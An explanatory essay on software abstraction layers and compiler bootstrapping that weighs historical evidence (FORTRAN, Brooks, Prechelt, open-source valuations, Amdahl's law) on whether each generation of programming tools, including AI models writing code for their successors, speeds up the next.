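# Software abstraction layers and AI progress: whether each generation of tools speeds up the next

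## What are abstraction layers, and how does software build the next generation of software?

Programmers build large software in layers. An abstraction layer is software that offers simple operations to the software built on it and hides how it performs them. A programmer writing a web browser can call an "open file" operation without having to think about how a disk stores data, because the operating system handles that.

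People also use layers to build new software with existing software. Programmers write a new compiler using an old one. Chip designers lay out a processor with programs that run on the previous processor, and AI companies now use their models to write code for those models' successors. Whether this loop makes each generation arrive faster than the last is an open question. Better tools are useful either way, but if the loop does have this effect, AI progress might speed up without anyone adding researchers or chips.

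### One line of code, from the framework down to the chip

Take a line from a program that trains a neural network in PyTorch, a popular piece of software for building such networks:

`y = x @ w`

Here `x` is a table of numbers holding the data, `w` is a table of weights, which training adjusts, and `@` is Python's sign for matrix multiplication. If each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this one line requires about 69 billion multiplications, each with an addition. The line doesn't specify a chip, a memory address or the order in which to do the calculations.

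PyTorch is a deep-learning framework, a layer that supplies the standard parts of neural networks. When a line of code combines tables of numbers, including the adjustable values `w`, PyTorch checks that the tables' sizes match, identifies which chip holds them, and records the operation so that it can later calculate how to adjust `w`. The programmer doesn't see these steps, and the same line runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

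The framework usually leaves the multiplication itself to a library, a collection of ready-made routines for other programs to use. It calls the library through an interface, the agreed set of operations through which one layer or component uses another. Here the interface is little more than a function name and a list of inputs that give the tables' locations, sizes and number format. The library contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy calculation on an AI chip. (The word "kernel" also refers to the core of an operating system, which is unrelated.) The multiplication kernel cuts the tables into tiles that fit into the chip's fastest memory and spreads the work over thousands of parallel threads. Getting that right can take a specialist weeks, but the framework's developers don't have to deal with it.

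Below the library is the driver, the software through which other programs control a device. It reserves memory on the chip, loads the kernel and queues the command to start it, in a format the manufacturer can change from one chip to the next. At the bottom are the chip's own instructions, such as "multiply these two small tiles and add the result to a third". Even these instructions hide the circuits that carry them out.

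Engineers wrote the kernel in a human-readable language, and a compiler produced those instructions from it. A compiler is a program that translates code from one language into another, usually into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers use it with a linker, which joins separately compiled pieces into one program, and with debuggers and test tools. Together these programs are called a toolchain. Every layer under the training line was built with a toolchain, and each toolchain is itself software built with an earlier one.

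### Why layers help

Even a badly divided program has layers, so the benefit of layers must depend on where the divisions fall. Parnas (1972) examined this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small program that a good programmer could finish in a week or two. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line ("the old man" also gives "old man the" and "man the old") and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

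Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, divided this program into modules in two ways. The first had a module for each processing step (read, rotate, sort and print) and a control module over them. These modules shared tables in memory, so the programmer of each had to know the tables' format. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, a principle Parnas called information hiding. Only the line-storage module depended on how the text was stored in memory. The others obtained a character by calling a function, `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. Parnas then listed decisions that a programmer might well want to reverse and examined which modules would need rewriting.

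| Change of plan | Modules to rewrite if divided by steps | Modules to rewrite if divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| New input format | One | One |
| Main memory no longer holds all the lines | Every module | Line storage |
| Different packing of characters in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Full copies of the rotations replace an index | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
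| Sorting happens on demand, not all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas pointed out that both versions could end up as identical machine code. They differed in the work required to write and change the program. Separate groups could also start earlier under the second scheme, because they had to agree only on function names and parameters, not on the layout of shared tables. These claims rest on one worked example and some class projects, and Parnas did not time anyone's work.

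He also warned that with so many small functions, the running program would waste time jumping between modules unless some tool could insert a function's code directly where it is called. Compilers now do this routinely. So a way of organising programs that was inefficient with the tools of 1972 became efficient with later ones, a small example of one generation's tools changing what the next can build.

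Parnas treated hierarchy as a separate matter. If each part of a program uses only the parts below it, a programmer can cut off the upper levels and, in Parnas's phrase, "start a new tree on the old trunk", so the lower layers can stay in use after the original program is gone. For example, his line-storage module could have served a question-answering system just as well.

Four years earlier, at a NATO conference in Garmisch, McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories had called for an industry to sell such parts. In *Mass Produced Software Components*, McIlroy (1969) acknowledged that programmers already had machine tools, namely compilers and assemblers, but they had no catalogue of parts. (An assembler translates short names for instructions into the numbers that a processor reads.) People who set out to write a compiler asked what table mechanism to build, never which existing one to use.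 Bell had about 100 general-purpose machines from a dozen manufacturers, and staff wrote much the same support software for each.

McIlroy's example was the sine function. Customers might want any of ten levels of precision, two number formats, five ranges of input and three degrees of protection against bad input, which makes 300 different routines. He conceded that a company would go broke writing them one at a time. But techniques already existed for automatically generating approximations of different precision, and editing tools could add or remove the protective code. He thought that perhaps only the choice of number format would force programmers to write fundamentally different routines. His plan for cheap parts therefore depended on software that writes other software, and much of the work in his imagined factory would go into those generating programs.

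The catalogue of small parts never really came about, and Lampson (2004), in *Software Components*, concluded that such parts had not worked and probably never would. He thought the nearest thing was the set of Unix commands that users chain together, feeding the output of one into the next. But he also held that the goal had been met in another way, and the paper's subtitle, *Only the Giants Survive*, suggests that it was through very large components. The framework under the training line fits that description, since programmers adopt it whole and few ever look for a separate sine routine.

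There is also a mathematical argument for building from finished parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if the telephone rings before it is finished, it falls apart. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When the telephone rings, Hora loses only the sub-assembly in progress. Assuming a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to complete a watch.

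His intuition was good but his sum was wrong. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer-systems course at MIT, gives a corrected derivation that he credits to Tom Leighton. If the probability of an interruption is p, the watchmaker needs on average T = 1/(1 − p) attempts to add any given part, and before each attempt all the earlier parts have to be in place. Write S(k) for the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts. Then

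S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0,

which adds up to

S(k) = T × (T^k − 1) / (T − 1).

If a watch has 1,000 parts and each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps on average to finish one. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or 1,174 in total. Tempus therefore needs about 1,973 times as many steps as Hora, which is about half of Simon's figure.

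Under the same formula, the result depends strongly on the rate of interruption. At one chance in a thousand, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116, so Hora is only about 1.5 times faster. If the telephone never rings, Hora is slower, with 1,110 steps against 1,000, because joining sub-assemblies also takes work. Simon did not want anyone to take his number seriously, and he was mainly thinking of biological evolution. In software, the equivalent of the telephone call is a bug or a change of plan, and the equivalent of the stable sub-assembly is a tested library that nobody has to reopen when new code built on it fails. Layers should therefore help most in large programs, where something is always going wrong. They can also do harm. Saltzer tells his students that a hierarchy may need more components or rule out a function that someone turns out to need, and that the right hierarchy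 can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

### How a compiler comes to compile itself

Bootstrapping means using an existing, simpler tool to build a better one, which then builds its own successor. Compilers are the standard example. Suppose programmers have designed a new language, N, and want a compiler for N that is itself written in N. They can build it as follows.

1. They write a compiler for N in an older language, say C. An existing C compiler turns it into a working program. It can be slow and crude.
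2. They write the compiler a second time, now in N, and use the crude program to compile it.
3. The compiler that results can read N, and its own source code is in N, so they have it compile itself. From here on they no longer need the C version.
4. As a check, they use the new copy to compile the same source once more. The last two copies should match byte for byte, and if they differ there is a bug somewhere.
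5. To add a feature to N, they extend the compiler so that it can translate the feature, but do not yet use the feature in the compiler's own source. Once that version works, the next one can use it.

Tim Hart and Mike Levin did something similar at MIT in 1962 for the language LISP. They wrote their compiler in LISP itself. Because they had no older LISP compiler to translate it, they ran it inside an interpreter, a program that executes code without translating it beforehand, and had it translate its own source code.

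The programmers can write the next compiler in a more comfortable language, and if the compiler produces fast code, it will itself run fast. But the check in step 4 also shows a limit of self-compilation. Once two successive copies match, compiling again changes nothing until a person edits the source.

### From 357 bytes to a C compiler

The recipe for N requires an existing C compiler, which itself had to be compiled with an earlier one, and so on. Most Linux distributions avoid retracing this chain by starting from a set of ready-made programs that everyone takes on trust. In Guix, one such distribution, these programs came to about 250 megabytes, and *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of its manual, describes auditing them as next to impossible. Auditing matters because an attacker who tampers with a compiler can make it plant a hidden entrance in every program it compiles, including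 the next version of the compiler, without leaving a trace in the source code.

In 2023 the Guix developers replaced the compiler binaries among these programs with something a person can read. Janneke (2023) announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that more than 22,000 software packages are now built from a 357-byte program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (base-16 notation for raw data), skips any comments, and writes out the byte that each pair represents. Its readable listing corresponds to the program byte for byte, so the developers count hex0 as source code. The program first rebuilds itself from that listing.

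A sister project called live-bootstrap builds up through the same lower layers. Its manual, by Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021), shows one fragment of code at several of these layers. The fragment is the point in a loop where the program checks whether it has finished and, if so, jumps to the end. The table shows that jump at successive layers, starting from the lowest. The C version is an illustration of the same idea.

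| Rung | Language of its source code | How a programmer writes the jump | What the programmer no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex0 | hex0 | `74 14` | Enter raw bytes |
| hex1 | hex0 | `0F84 %b` | Count the distance of the jump (20 bytes in the hex0 version) |
| hex2 | hex1 | `74 !loop_options_done` | Make do with one-letter labels |
| M0 | hex2 | `je %loop_options_done` | Remember the number of each instruction |
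| cc_x86 | M0 | `while (i != end)` | Write jumps at all |

M0 is a very simple assembler with a single keyword, `DEFINE`, which attaches a name to a string of digits. cc_x86 is a compiler for a small subset of C. People use it to compile only one C program, M2-Planet, a compiler for a larger subset. Developers have to write each of the tools before M2-Planet separately for each type of processor, but M2-Planet can generate code for several, so most of the later work carries over from one to another. M2-Planet compiles portable replacements for the earlier tools, including M1, the successor to M0, and then a fresh copy of itself. The sequence also includes a few small helper programs, such as catm, which only joins files together.

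The next step is Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C that M2-Planet can compile. Mes is an interpreter for Scheme, a dialect of LISP, and it runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme. The live-bootstrap developers build Mes twice, and Askayo and colleagues report that the second copy is faster and less buggy. MesCC then compiles TinyCC, a small C compiler that covers nearly the whole language. This takes 27 patches, and the developers then recompile TinyCC three times to add features such as numbers with a fractional part.

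TinyCC can compile real software, but only if that software is old. On the Guix route, it leads to version 2.95.3 of GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, along with a linker and a C library of similar age. Janneke's chart of the ladder ends at GCC 4.9.4, an ordinary, full C compiler that can be used to build newer versions.

In 2023, Guix still depended on two pieces of existing software: a ready-made 25-megabyte program that ran the early steps, and a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on which everything ran. The live-bootstrap developers have worked on removing the second dependency. They start from a tiny kernel written in hex0, move on to Fiwix, a simple imitation of an early Linux kernel, and build Linux from that. The Guix version also worked only on the processor family common in PCs, though the GNU Mes developers had added support for two types of ARM processor by version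 0.26.1.

People wrote the source code for every tool in the chain, and the original 357 bytes did not contain the later compilers. Each tool let people write the next one in a shorter and more readable form. The chain therefore explains how a very large tool can be built up from a very small one, but not how long that takes.

The path from simple tools to modern ones also needs maintenance, because new versions can depend on more software. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, and building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. Janneke complains that much of what the GNU developers knew about bootstrapping in the early 1990s had since been forgotten. The convenient old GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V, a newer family of processors, and Janneke says the first official version that does cannot be bootstrapped, because building it takes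 C++. A developer, Ekaitz Zarraga, had to adapt the RISC-V support to work in the older GCC 4.6.5. For the language Perl, live-bootstrap has to build five old versions in turn, because each can build only a slightly newer one.

### A one-time gain, a faster rate or a rising rate

A new tool can raise output once, raise the rate of progress, or make that rate keep rising. People who say a tool "speeds things up" may mean any of these, and the three effects lead to very different results over time.

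Suppose a team's capacity to build software is 100 on some scale and grows by 10 per cent a year with its present tools. A tool that brings a one-time gain of 50 per cent raises the level to 150 immediately, and growth then continues at 10 per cent a year. A tool that speeds up growth leaves the level at 100 at first but raises the rate to 20 per cent a year. With a rising rate, growth is 10 per cent in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on, because each year's improvement goes into the tools for the next.

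| Year | No new tool | One-time gain | Faster rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 165 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 200 | 173 | 172 |
| 5 | 161 | 242 | 249 | 360 |
| 10 | 259 | 389 | 619 | 6,704 |

After three years the one-time gain is still ahead, and the other two are nearly equal. Someone with only three years of records would probably choose the wrong tool. By year ten the rising rate is ahead of the one-time gain by a factor of 17. So the size of a speed-up just after a tool arrives is poor evidence of which column the tool belongs in.

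The columns also overlap, because one-time gains that arrive steadily amount to a faster growth rate. A team that usually grows 10 per cent a year, and also gets a new one-time gain of about 9 per cent every year, grows at about 20 per cent a year (1.10 × 1.09 is roughly 1.20). The rate keeps rising only if the gains get bigger or more frequent. For tools alone to cause that, each tool must save more work on building the next one than the next one's greater difficulty adds.

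The cause of a rising rate also matters, because progress can speed up just from a company hiring more people or buying more chips every year. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in such outside inputs. Neither Parnas nor McIlroy measured how much faster anyone worked, so their arguments are not enough to place any tool in this table. That requires records of how long programmers took to do a job before and after a new layer arrived.

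## How much did each new layer speed up programmers?

Some of the earliest records come from FORTRAN, a language IBM developed between 1954 and 1957 for its 704 computer. FORTRAN let people write formulas much as they would on paper, and a compiler turned them into machine instructions. The usual alternative was assembly language, in which the programmer spells out nearly every instruction.

Backus, Beeber and colleagues reported in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957) that about two-thirds of the cost of solving a scientific problem on a large computer went on preparing the problem, and that planning, writing and debugging the program took more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. They hoped FORTRAN would cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. Building the compiler took them two and a half years and 18 person-years of work.

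"The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System" describes one job done with the finished system, though it notes that a single case picked by a system's own developers seldom gives a good measure of the system's usefulness. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and wrote the program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The computer took six minutes to translate these into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong, but by studying it the programmer traced the error to one statement, and the program worked after he rewrote it. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

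### Why the measure changes the answer

Each FORTRAN statement in that job stood for about 21 machine instructions, but the programmer did not finish 20 times sooner. The table shows the gain calculated in several ways, assuming an eight-hour day and leaving out debugging. The last row also assumes a day of planning in either language, an invented figure.

| Measure | By hand (his estimate) | In FORTRAN | Apparent effect of FORTRAN |
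|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written per hour | 42 | 12 | 3.5 times lower |
| Machine instructions produced per hour | 42 | 250 | 6 times higher |
| Hours of coding | 24 | 4 | 6 times faster |
| Hours of planning and coding | 32 | 12 | 2.7 times faster |

If productivity were measured in lines of code, FORTRAN would appear to have made this programmer much less productive. Lines are easy to count, but counting them understates productivity in a language that does more per line. Counting machine instructions avoids this problem, but it overstates productivity when a bad compiler generates bloated code.

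Function points are an attempt to count what a program does for its users instead. An analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs, queries and files, weights each for complexity, and adds them up. The total should be the same whatever language the programmer chose. In the FORTRAN example, function points per hour would therefore rise by a factor of 6 if the analyst counted only coding hours, and by 2.7 if planning counted too. But some difficult programs have very little for the analyst to list. The matrix-multiplication kernel described earlier can take a specialist weeks to write, yet it would score almost nothing because it takes in two tables and puts out one.

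Time to finish is closest to what most people mean by speed, but it's hard to compare fairly. A programmer who does the same job twice benefits from the first attempt, and if two programmers do it, one may be better than the other. An experimenter therefore needs many people to write the same program, which is expensive, so the program is usually small. If nobody would have attempted a project without the tool, there is no earlier time to compare it with.

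### FORTRAN after a year of use

The job with 47 statements was unusual. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958), written after the system had been in use for about a year and a half, put the average at seven machine instructions per statement, not counting ready-made subroutines. That is a third of the ratio for the 47-statement job.

Backus also had some evidence on cost. Most computer centres could not say accurately what they spent on programming, but the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of programming time and of the machine time used in debugging. It had done many jobs in assembly language and many in FORTRAN, and its average cost per debugged instruction was about one-fourth as high with FORTRAN. Comparing cost per instruction was reasonable because Backus reported that, for a given job, the two methods produced programs of about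 the same length and speed.

This is better evidence than a programmer's guess about his own work, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The Service Bureau did not write every program in both languages, and it may have used FORTRAN for the jobs that suited the language. Backus also said that elapsed programming time had often fallen by a factor of ten, but he didn't say how often or who had timed it.

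Backus wrote that programming and debugging in assembly language usually made up a half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If FORTRAN cut that part fourfold and left the other costs unchanged, the total cost fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3.

Programmers evidently valued this. In April 1958, a survey of 26 computer centres with a 704 found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems, and newer centres often used it for 80 per cent or more. Some programmers used it for work they might otherwise have given up on. Backus mentioned a program for proving theorems in geometry, which its writers expected to need 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements and about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people writing such programs felt the task would be virtually impossible if they also had to handle the machine's details. The ratios above don't include this benefit,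 which may have been more important for later generations of software.

### Estimates for other high-level languages

FORTRAN was an early high-level language, meaning one that hides the details of the processor. Nearly thirty years after its release, Brooks (1986) wrote in *No Silver Bullet* that most observers credited such languages with "at least a factor of five in productivity". Brooks had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, but he gave no measurement to support that figure. He considered the effect of time-sharing major but smaller. Time-sharing let programmers get results in seconds instead of waiting for a batch of jobs to run. He also said that people perceived Unix and Interlisp, each a set of tools designed to work together, to have raised productivity by whole-number factors.

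Brooks had collected figures a decade earlier for his book *The Mythical Man-Month*. A handbook by E. A. Nelson of the System Development Corporation, cited in the book's notes, gives an average three-to-one improvement for high-level languages, with wide variation. The chapter *Calling the Shot* cites Fernando Corbató of MIT, who led the development of Multics, an operating system written mostly in the high-level language PL/I. Corbató reported an average of 1,200 debugged lines per person per year. Each line did the work of three to five words of handwritten machine code, so the yearly output was equivalent to 3,600 to 6,000 words.

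Corbató thought that programmers produce a fairly constant number of lines whatever the language. *Lines of code and programmer time* (Elkner, 2003) reproduces a passage from a 1969 article in which he said that "the number of debugged lines of source code per day is about the same" in assembly language and in a compiled one. Brooks's notes cite W. M. Taliaffero, who found a constant 2,400 statements a year in assembly language, FORTRAN and COBOL. The FORTRAN team, who had to write their compiler without FORTRAN, came fairly close to that rate. The compiler had about 25,000 instructions, or roughly 1,400 per person per year.

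Under this rule, FORTRAN's average of seven machine instructions per statement would imply a sevenfold saving, but the Service Bureau's records showed a fourfold one. If the Bureau's programs had the average ratio, each FORTRAN statement cost about 1.75 times as much as a line of assembly. That seems plausible, since a statement containing a whole formula takes more thought than an instruction to add two numbers. The rule may be a fair first guess, but it probably overstates the gain from very concise languages.

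The kind of program matters at least as much as the language. By Brooks's rule of thumb, compilers are three times as hard to write as ordinary applications, and operating systems are three times as hard as compilers. A team that moved from writing applications in assembly language to writing an operating system in PL/I could therefore see its output per person fall, even if PL/I made programming easier.

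With enough projects, researchers can allow for some of these differences. Harrison and Adrangi (1986), in *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, analysed 279 US Department of Defense software projects written in assembly language, COBOL, FORTRAN or PL/I. They found that any of the high-level languages reduced the effort needed for a project of a given size. This agrees with the direction of the earlier estimates and draws on much more data. The choice of language can still distort the comparison, because teams tend to keep assembly language for programs that must run very fast or fit into very little memory, and those are slow to write in any language.

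A new layer can also take a lot of time before it saves any. Former Multics developers recall on the website Multicians that the project hired a company called Digitek to supply a PL/I compiler and had nothing usable after a year. McIlroy, the advocate of mass-produced components mentioned earlier, and his colleague Robert Morris then wrote a compiler for part of the language in a few months. They were quick partly because they had TMG, a tool for writing compilers, and partly because by then they knew exactly what code they wanted the compiler to produce.

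Their compiler worked, but on MIT's overloaded time-sharing system it could take all afternoon to translate a program of a few hundred lines. One simple statement might become a page of machine code. The Multics developers eventually agreed to use only the PL/I features that the compiler handled well, and checked one another's code to enforce this, which made the system much faster. Corbató's figure of 1,200 lines a year does not measure how much the compiler slowed down the people who had to run the resulting code.

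### The same program in seven languages

The cleanest comparison would give the same job to many programmers in several languages. Prechelt (2000) came close in *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl*. He collected 80 versions, written by 74 programmers, of a program that encodes telephone numbers as words from a dictionary. He compared the versions' length, speed, memory use and reliability, and the effort that went into writing them.

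All seven languages are far more abstract than assembly. C, C++ and Java are the more conventional ones, while Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl are scripting languages, which generally handle more routine work for the programmer, such as reserving memory and determining each variable's data type. Prechelt therefore tested a later increase in abstraction than Backus did.

Programmers were more productive in the scripting languages for this task. Their scripts often ran faster and used less memory than the Java programs, and did not do much worse than those in C and C++. But the differences between languages tended to be smaller than the differences between programmers using the same language. So if a company moves one project to a new language and the project goes well, the success may be due mainly to the people on it. For the same reason, the Service Bureau's averages over many jobs are more reliable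 evidence than a single success story.

The way Prechelt found his programmers weakens the comparison of effort. The C, C++ and Java programs came from graduate students taking part in an experiment on a different question. For the scripting languages, he posted a web page titled *My language is "better" than your language!?* that asked volunteers to email him their programs by 18 December 1999. Such volunteers are likely to be keen on their language and good at it. He also could not observe them working, so he had to rely on the hours they reported.

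In the published version, *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages*, Prechelt called his comparison narrow but homogeneous. Everyone solved the same problem, and each language had several programmers, which evened out some of the differences in skill. But the problem was a short exercise in searching and handling text, which scripting languages are good at. The results give little idea of how the languages would compare on a program that fifty people maintain for ten years.

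### What reuse saves

Programmers can also reuse code instead of writing it. Much of the code they reuse is now open source, meaning anyone may read, change and share it without paying. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School tried to estimate the value of this code in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024).

According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers started with two datasets, one of the open-source code that goes into companies' products and one of the open-source code that visitors encounter on companies' websites. They then estimated what it would cost to write this software from scratch. Tidelift's *Eight trillion dollars, the new valuation of open source* explains that they based these costs on the size of the code.

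The estimated cost of writing every widely used package once is $4.15 billion. If each company that uses a package had to write it separately, the estimated cost would be $8.8 trillion, over 2,000 times as much. For example, a package that costs $1 million to write and is used by 2,000 companies would add $1 million to the smaller total and $2 billion to the larger one.

The researchers also concluded that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. The world actually spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion to that and dividing the sum by $3.4 trillion gives 3.6, which is close to their figure.

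The smaller total is easier to interpret. It is a rough replacement cost, and it shows how little work went into software that a great many companies depend on. The larger total assumes that each company rewrites every package it uses, as Nagle states in his summary in a blog post called *Questioning the value of open source software*. In practice, some companies would surely buy a shared product from a supplier, as they did before open source was common, and others would do without. If three suppliers each wrote a rival version of the $1 million package, the total cost of writing it would be $3 million, not $2 billion. Customers would pay more than $3 million, because the suppliers would want a profit, but probably nowhere near $2 billion.

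So the 3.5 is better read as a ceiling than as a measured speed-up. The estimate itself is also uncertain. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the study's range for the value to users as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. By the same arithmetic as before, companies would spend between 1.8 and 4.9 times as much. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research. The estimate also starts from the size of the code, so like every measure based on lines, it counts a bloated package for more than a compact one that does the same job.

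Even if this figure were perfectly accurate, it would not give a rate of progress, because it compares the present with an imagined present without open-source software, and that difference built up over decades. The figure overstates the benefit by leaving out the time programmers spend finding packages, learning how they work and repairing their own code when a package changes. It also understates the benefit by leaving out products that nobody would have started without free components, much as the FORTRAN ratios leave out the geometry program.

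### Kurzweil's six-year doubling

All the figures so far compare having a tool with not having it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on speech recognition, instead estimated a rate of growth. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, he wrote that software productivity doubles about every six years, while processor performance per dollar doubles about every year.

He based the estimate on his own experience. He wrote that three or four people could now do in a few months what might have taken a team of a dozen or more at least a year twenty-five years earlier. He credited better development tools, libraries and support systems.

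His description allows a rough check. Twelve people working for a year put in 144 person-months. If "a few months" means three or four, today's team puts in 9 to 16 person-months, so productivity rose 9- to 16-fold. That implies productivity doubled every six to eight years, growing about 9 to 12 per cent a year. Kurzweil's six years is at the fast end of this range, though he added "or more".

The comparison is the weak point, because he relied on his memory of his own teams and didn't list the projects or say how he judged their results comparable. His later teams also had far faster computers, and after forty years of practice he may have become better at choosing staff and problems. Better tools might explain most of the improvement or only part of it.

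Kurzweil's speech-recognition example is more striking but is weaker evidence about how fast programmers work. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a package that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and required the user to pause between words. By the time of the essay, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. These improvements could have come without anyone writing software more quickly, since a company can charge less for a program simply because it sells more copies, and faster processors can run methods that were once too slow to sell.

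Kurzweil's estimate also compares only two dates, the past and the present, so it can't distinguish steady growth from a couple of large jumps. Doubling every six years multiplies output by about 18 over 25 years. Two one-time gains the size of the Service Bureau's fourfold saving would multiply it by 16, with no growth in between. To tell these apart, Kurzweil would have needed similar projects from several intermediate dates, and still more to see whether the growth rate itself was rising.

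## What limits the gains from adding layers?

Brooks credited high-level languages with a fivefold gain in productivity but expected smaller gains from later languages. In *No Silver Bullet*, he predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, because tools remove only one kind of difficulty.

Fred Brooks distinguished accidental from essential complexity in software. Accidental complexity comes from the means of expressing a program, such as a language that makes the programmer keep track of individual bits, or a machine with too little memory. (He used "accidental" in Aristotle's sense, which is roughly "incidental".) Essential complexity is the difficulty of deciding exactly what the software must do, including what data it holds, how those data are related and which algorithms it uses. A payroll program has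 to handle someone who changes jobs mid-month, whatever language it is written in.

Brooks gave several reasons why the essential part of building software, deciding what the program should say, stays harder than writing it in code. Programmers turn repeated pieces of code into a single subroutine, so a larger program contains more different parts, not more copies of the same ones. Software has to fit other systems and the rules of human institutions, many of which are arbitrary. Users who like a program keep asking for changes to it. No single drawing captures a program's structure the way a floor plan captures a building's.

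He then looked for the point at which each tool of his day would stop helping. A language can at most supply every construct the programmer has in mind, and adding more features after that makes it harder to use. Time-sharing can shorten the wait for a result, but nobody notices improvements below about a tenth of a second. He believed programmers already spent most of their day thinking and would still do so with machines ten times as fast. He also doubted that AI would bring a tenfold gain. The most advanced AI he considered was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. He thought such systems might provide a valuable service by passing on the best programmers' experience to beginners.

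### How much can a tool save if it does only part of the work?

If accidental work takes up less than nine-tenths of a project, removing all of it cannot make the project ten times faster. *Against essential and accidental complexity*, an essay that disputes Brooks's conclusion, identifies this as an Amdahl's law argument. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, used similar reasoning in 1967 about the limits of running a program on many processors at once.

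The general formula is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of time, and a tool affects a share f of it. If the tool makes that share s times faster, it now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). The table gives the overall speed-up for three possible values of f.

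| Share of work that is accidental | Accidental work goes twice as fast | Accidental work goes ten times as fast | Accidental work disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

By the same arithmetic, equally good tools can bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose 80 per cent of a 100-day project is accidental work, and each new tool halves the accidental work that remains. The project falls to 60 days, then 40, 30 and 25. The successive tools speed it up by factors of 1.67, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.2, because none of them shortens the 20 days of essential work. For progress to keep accelerating, later tools would have to reduce the essential work too.

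The maximum gain depends on f, which Brooks did not measure. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, a chapter of the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he estimated that accidental work had fallen to half the total or less. If so, tools that eliminated all of it could at most double a programmer's speed. He admitted that the estimate was only his opinion and said that measurement could in principle settle the question. He also noted that none of his critics had claimed a share as high as nine-tenths.

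The formula also assumes that the project stays the same. Like the FORTRAN ratios, it therefore leaves out programs that nobody would have attempted without the tool.

### Can programmers avoid the essential work?

In 1992 the computer scientist David Harel challenged Brooks's division between essential and accidental difficulties. He imagined someone publishing Brooks's paper in 1952, just before decades of large improvements. Its prediction would obviously have failed, and Harel took this as a reason to doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of difficulty. Brooks replied that nobody in 1952 could have denied that accidental difficulties took up much of the work. That answers the historical point, but the boundary is still a problem. Brooks counts algorithms as essential, yet a programmer who calls a ready-made sorting routine doesn't have to devise the algorithm, so work that was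 essential for the routine's author is no longer necessary for its user.

Brad Cox, who promoted interchangeable software components, replied to Brooks in 1990 that reusing components was a way to attack the essential difficulty, and Brooks agreed enthusiastically. Cox's later article, *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*, presents the silver bullet as a cultural change rather than a new technology, with economic pressure driving a "software industrial revolution". In a note above his scanned copy of Brooks's paper, Cox wrote that he took the disagreement seriously enough to found a company on it.

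In 1986, Brooks recommended buying software. He pointed out that n copies of a program effectively multiply its developers' productivity by n, and that a $100,000 package cost only about as much as a year of a programmer's work. He attributed the rise of such packages mainly to cheaper computers. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million machine might spend another $250,000 on a customised payroll program. Later buyers of $50,000 machines couldn't afford that, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit a standard package. Some of the saving therefore came from customers giving up part of what they had wanted.

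Reuse requires extra work. According to *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, the software consultant Ed Yourdon estimated that a reusable component takes twice as much effort to build as one written for a single project, while Brooks estimated three times as much. Finding a component and learning to use it also takes time. Brooks mentioned libraries with over 3,000 classes (templates for software objects), many of which needed 10 to 20 settings.

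Suppose this searching and learning takes each project a quarter of the effort of writing the component. With Brooks's threefold estimate, reuse breaks even at the fourth project and saves effort after that. However many projects share the component, though, none can do that part of the work more than four times as fast. The quarter is an invented figure, but some such limit exists as long as people have to find and understand what they reuse.

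Van Snyder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told Brooks that programmers reuse mathematical software because it is hard to write and easy to specify in standard notation. A matrix-multiplication kernel is a good example. Most business software is harder to specify, because customers often can't say exactly what they need until they have tried a version. Reuse is also of limited help to people working on something new, because no library contains a design that nobody has worked out yet.

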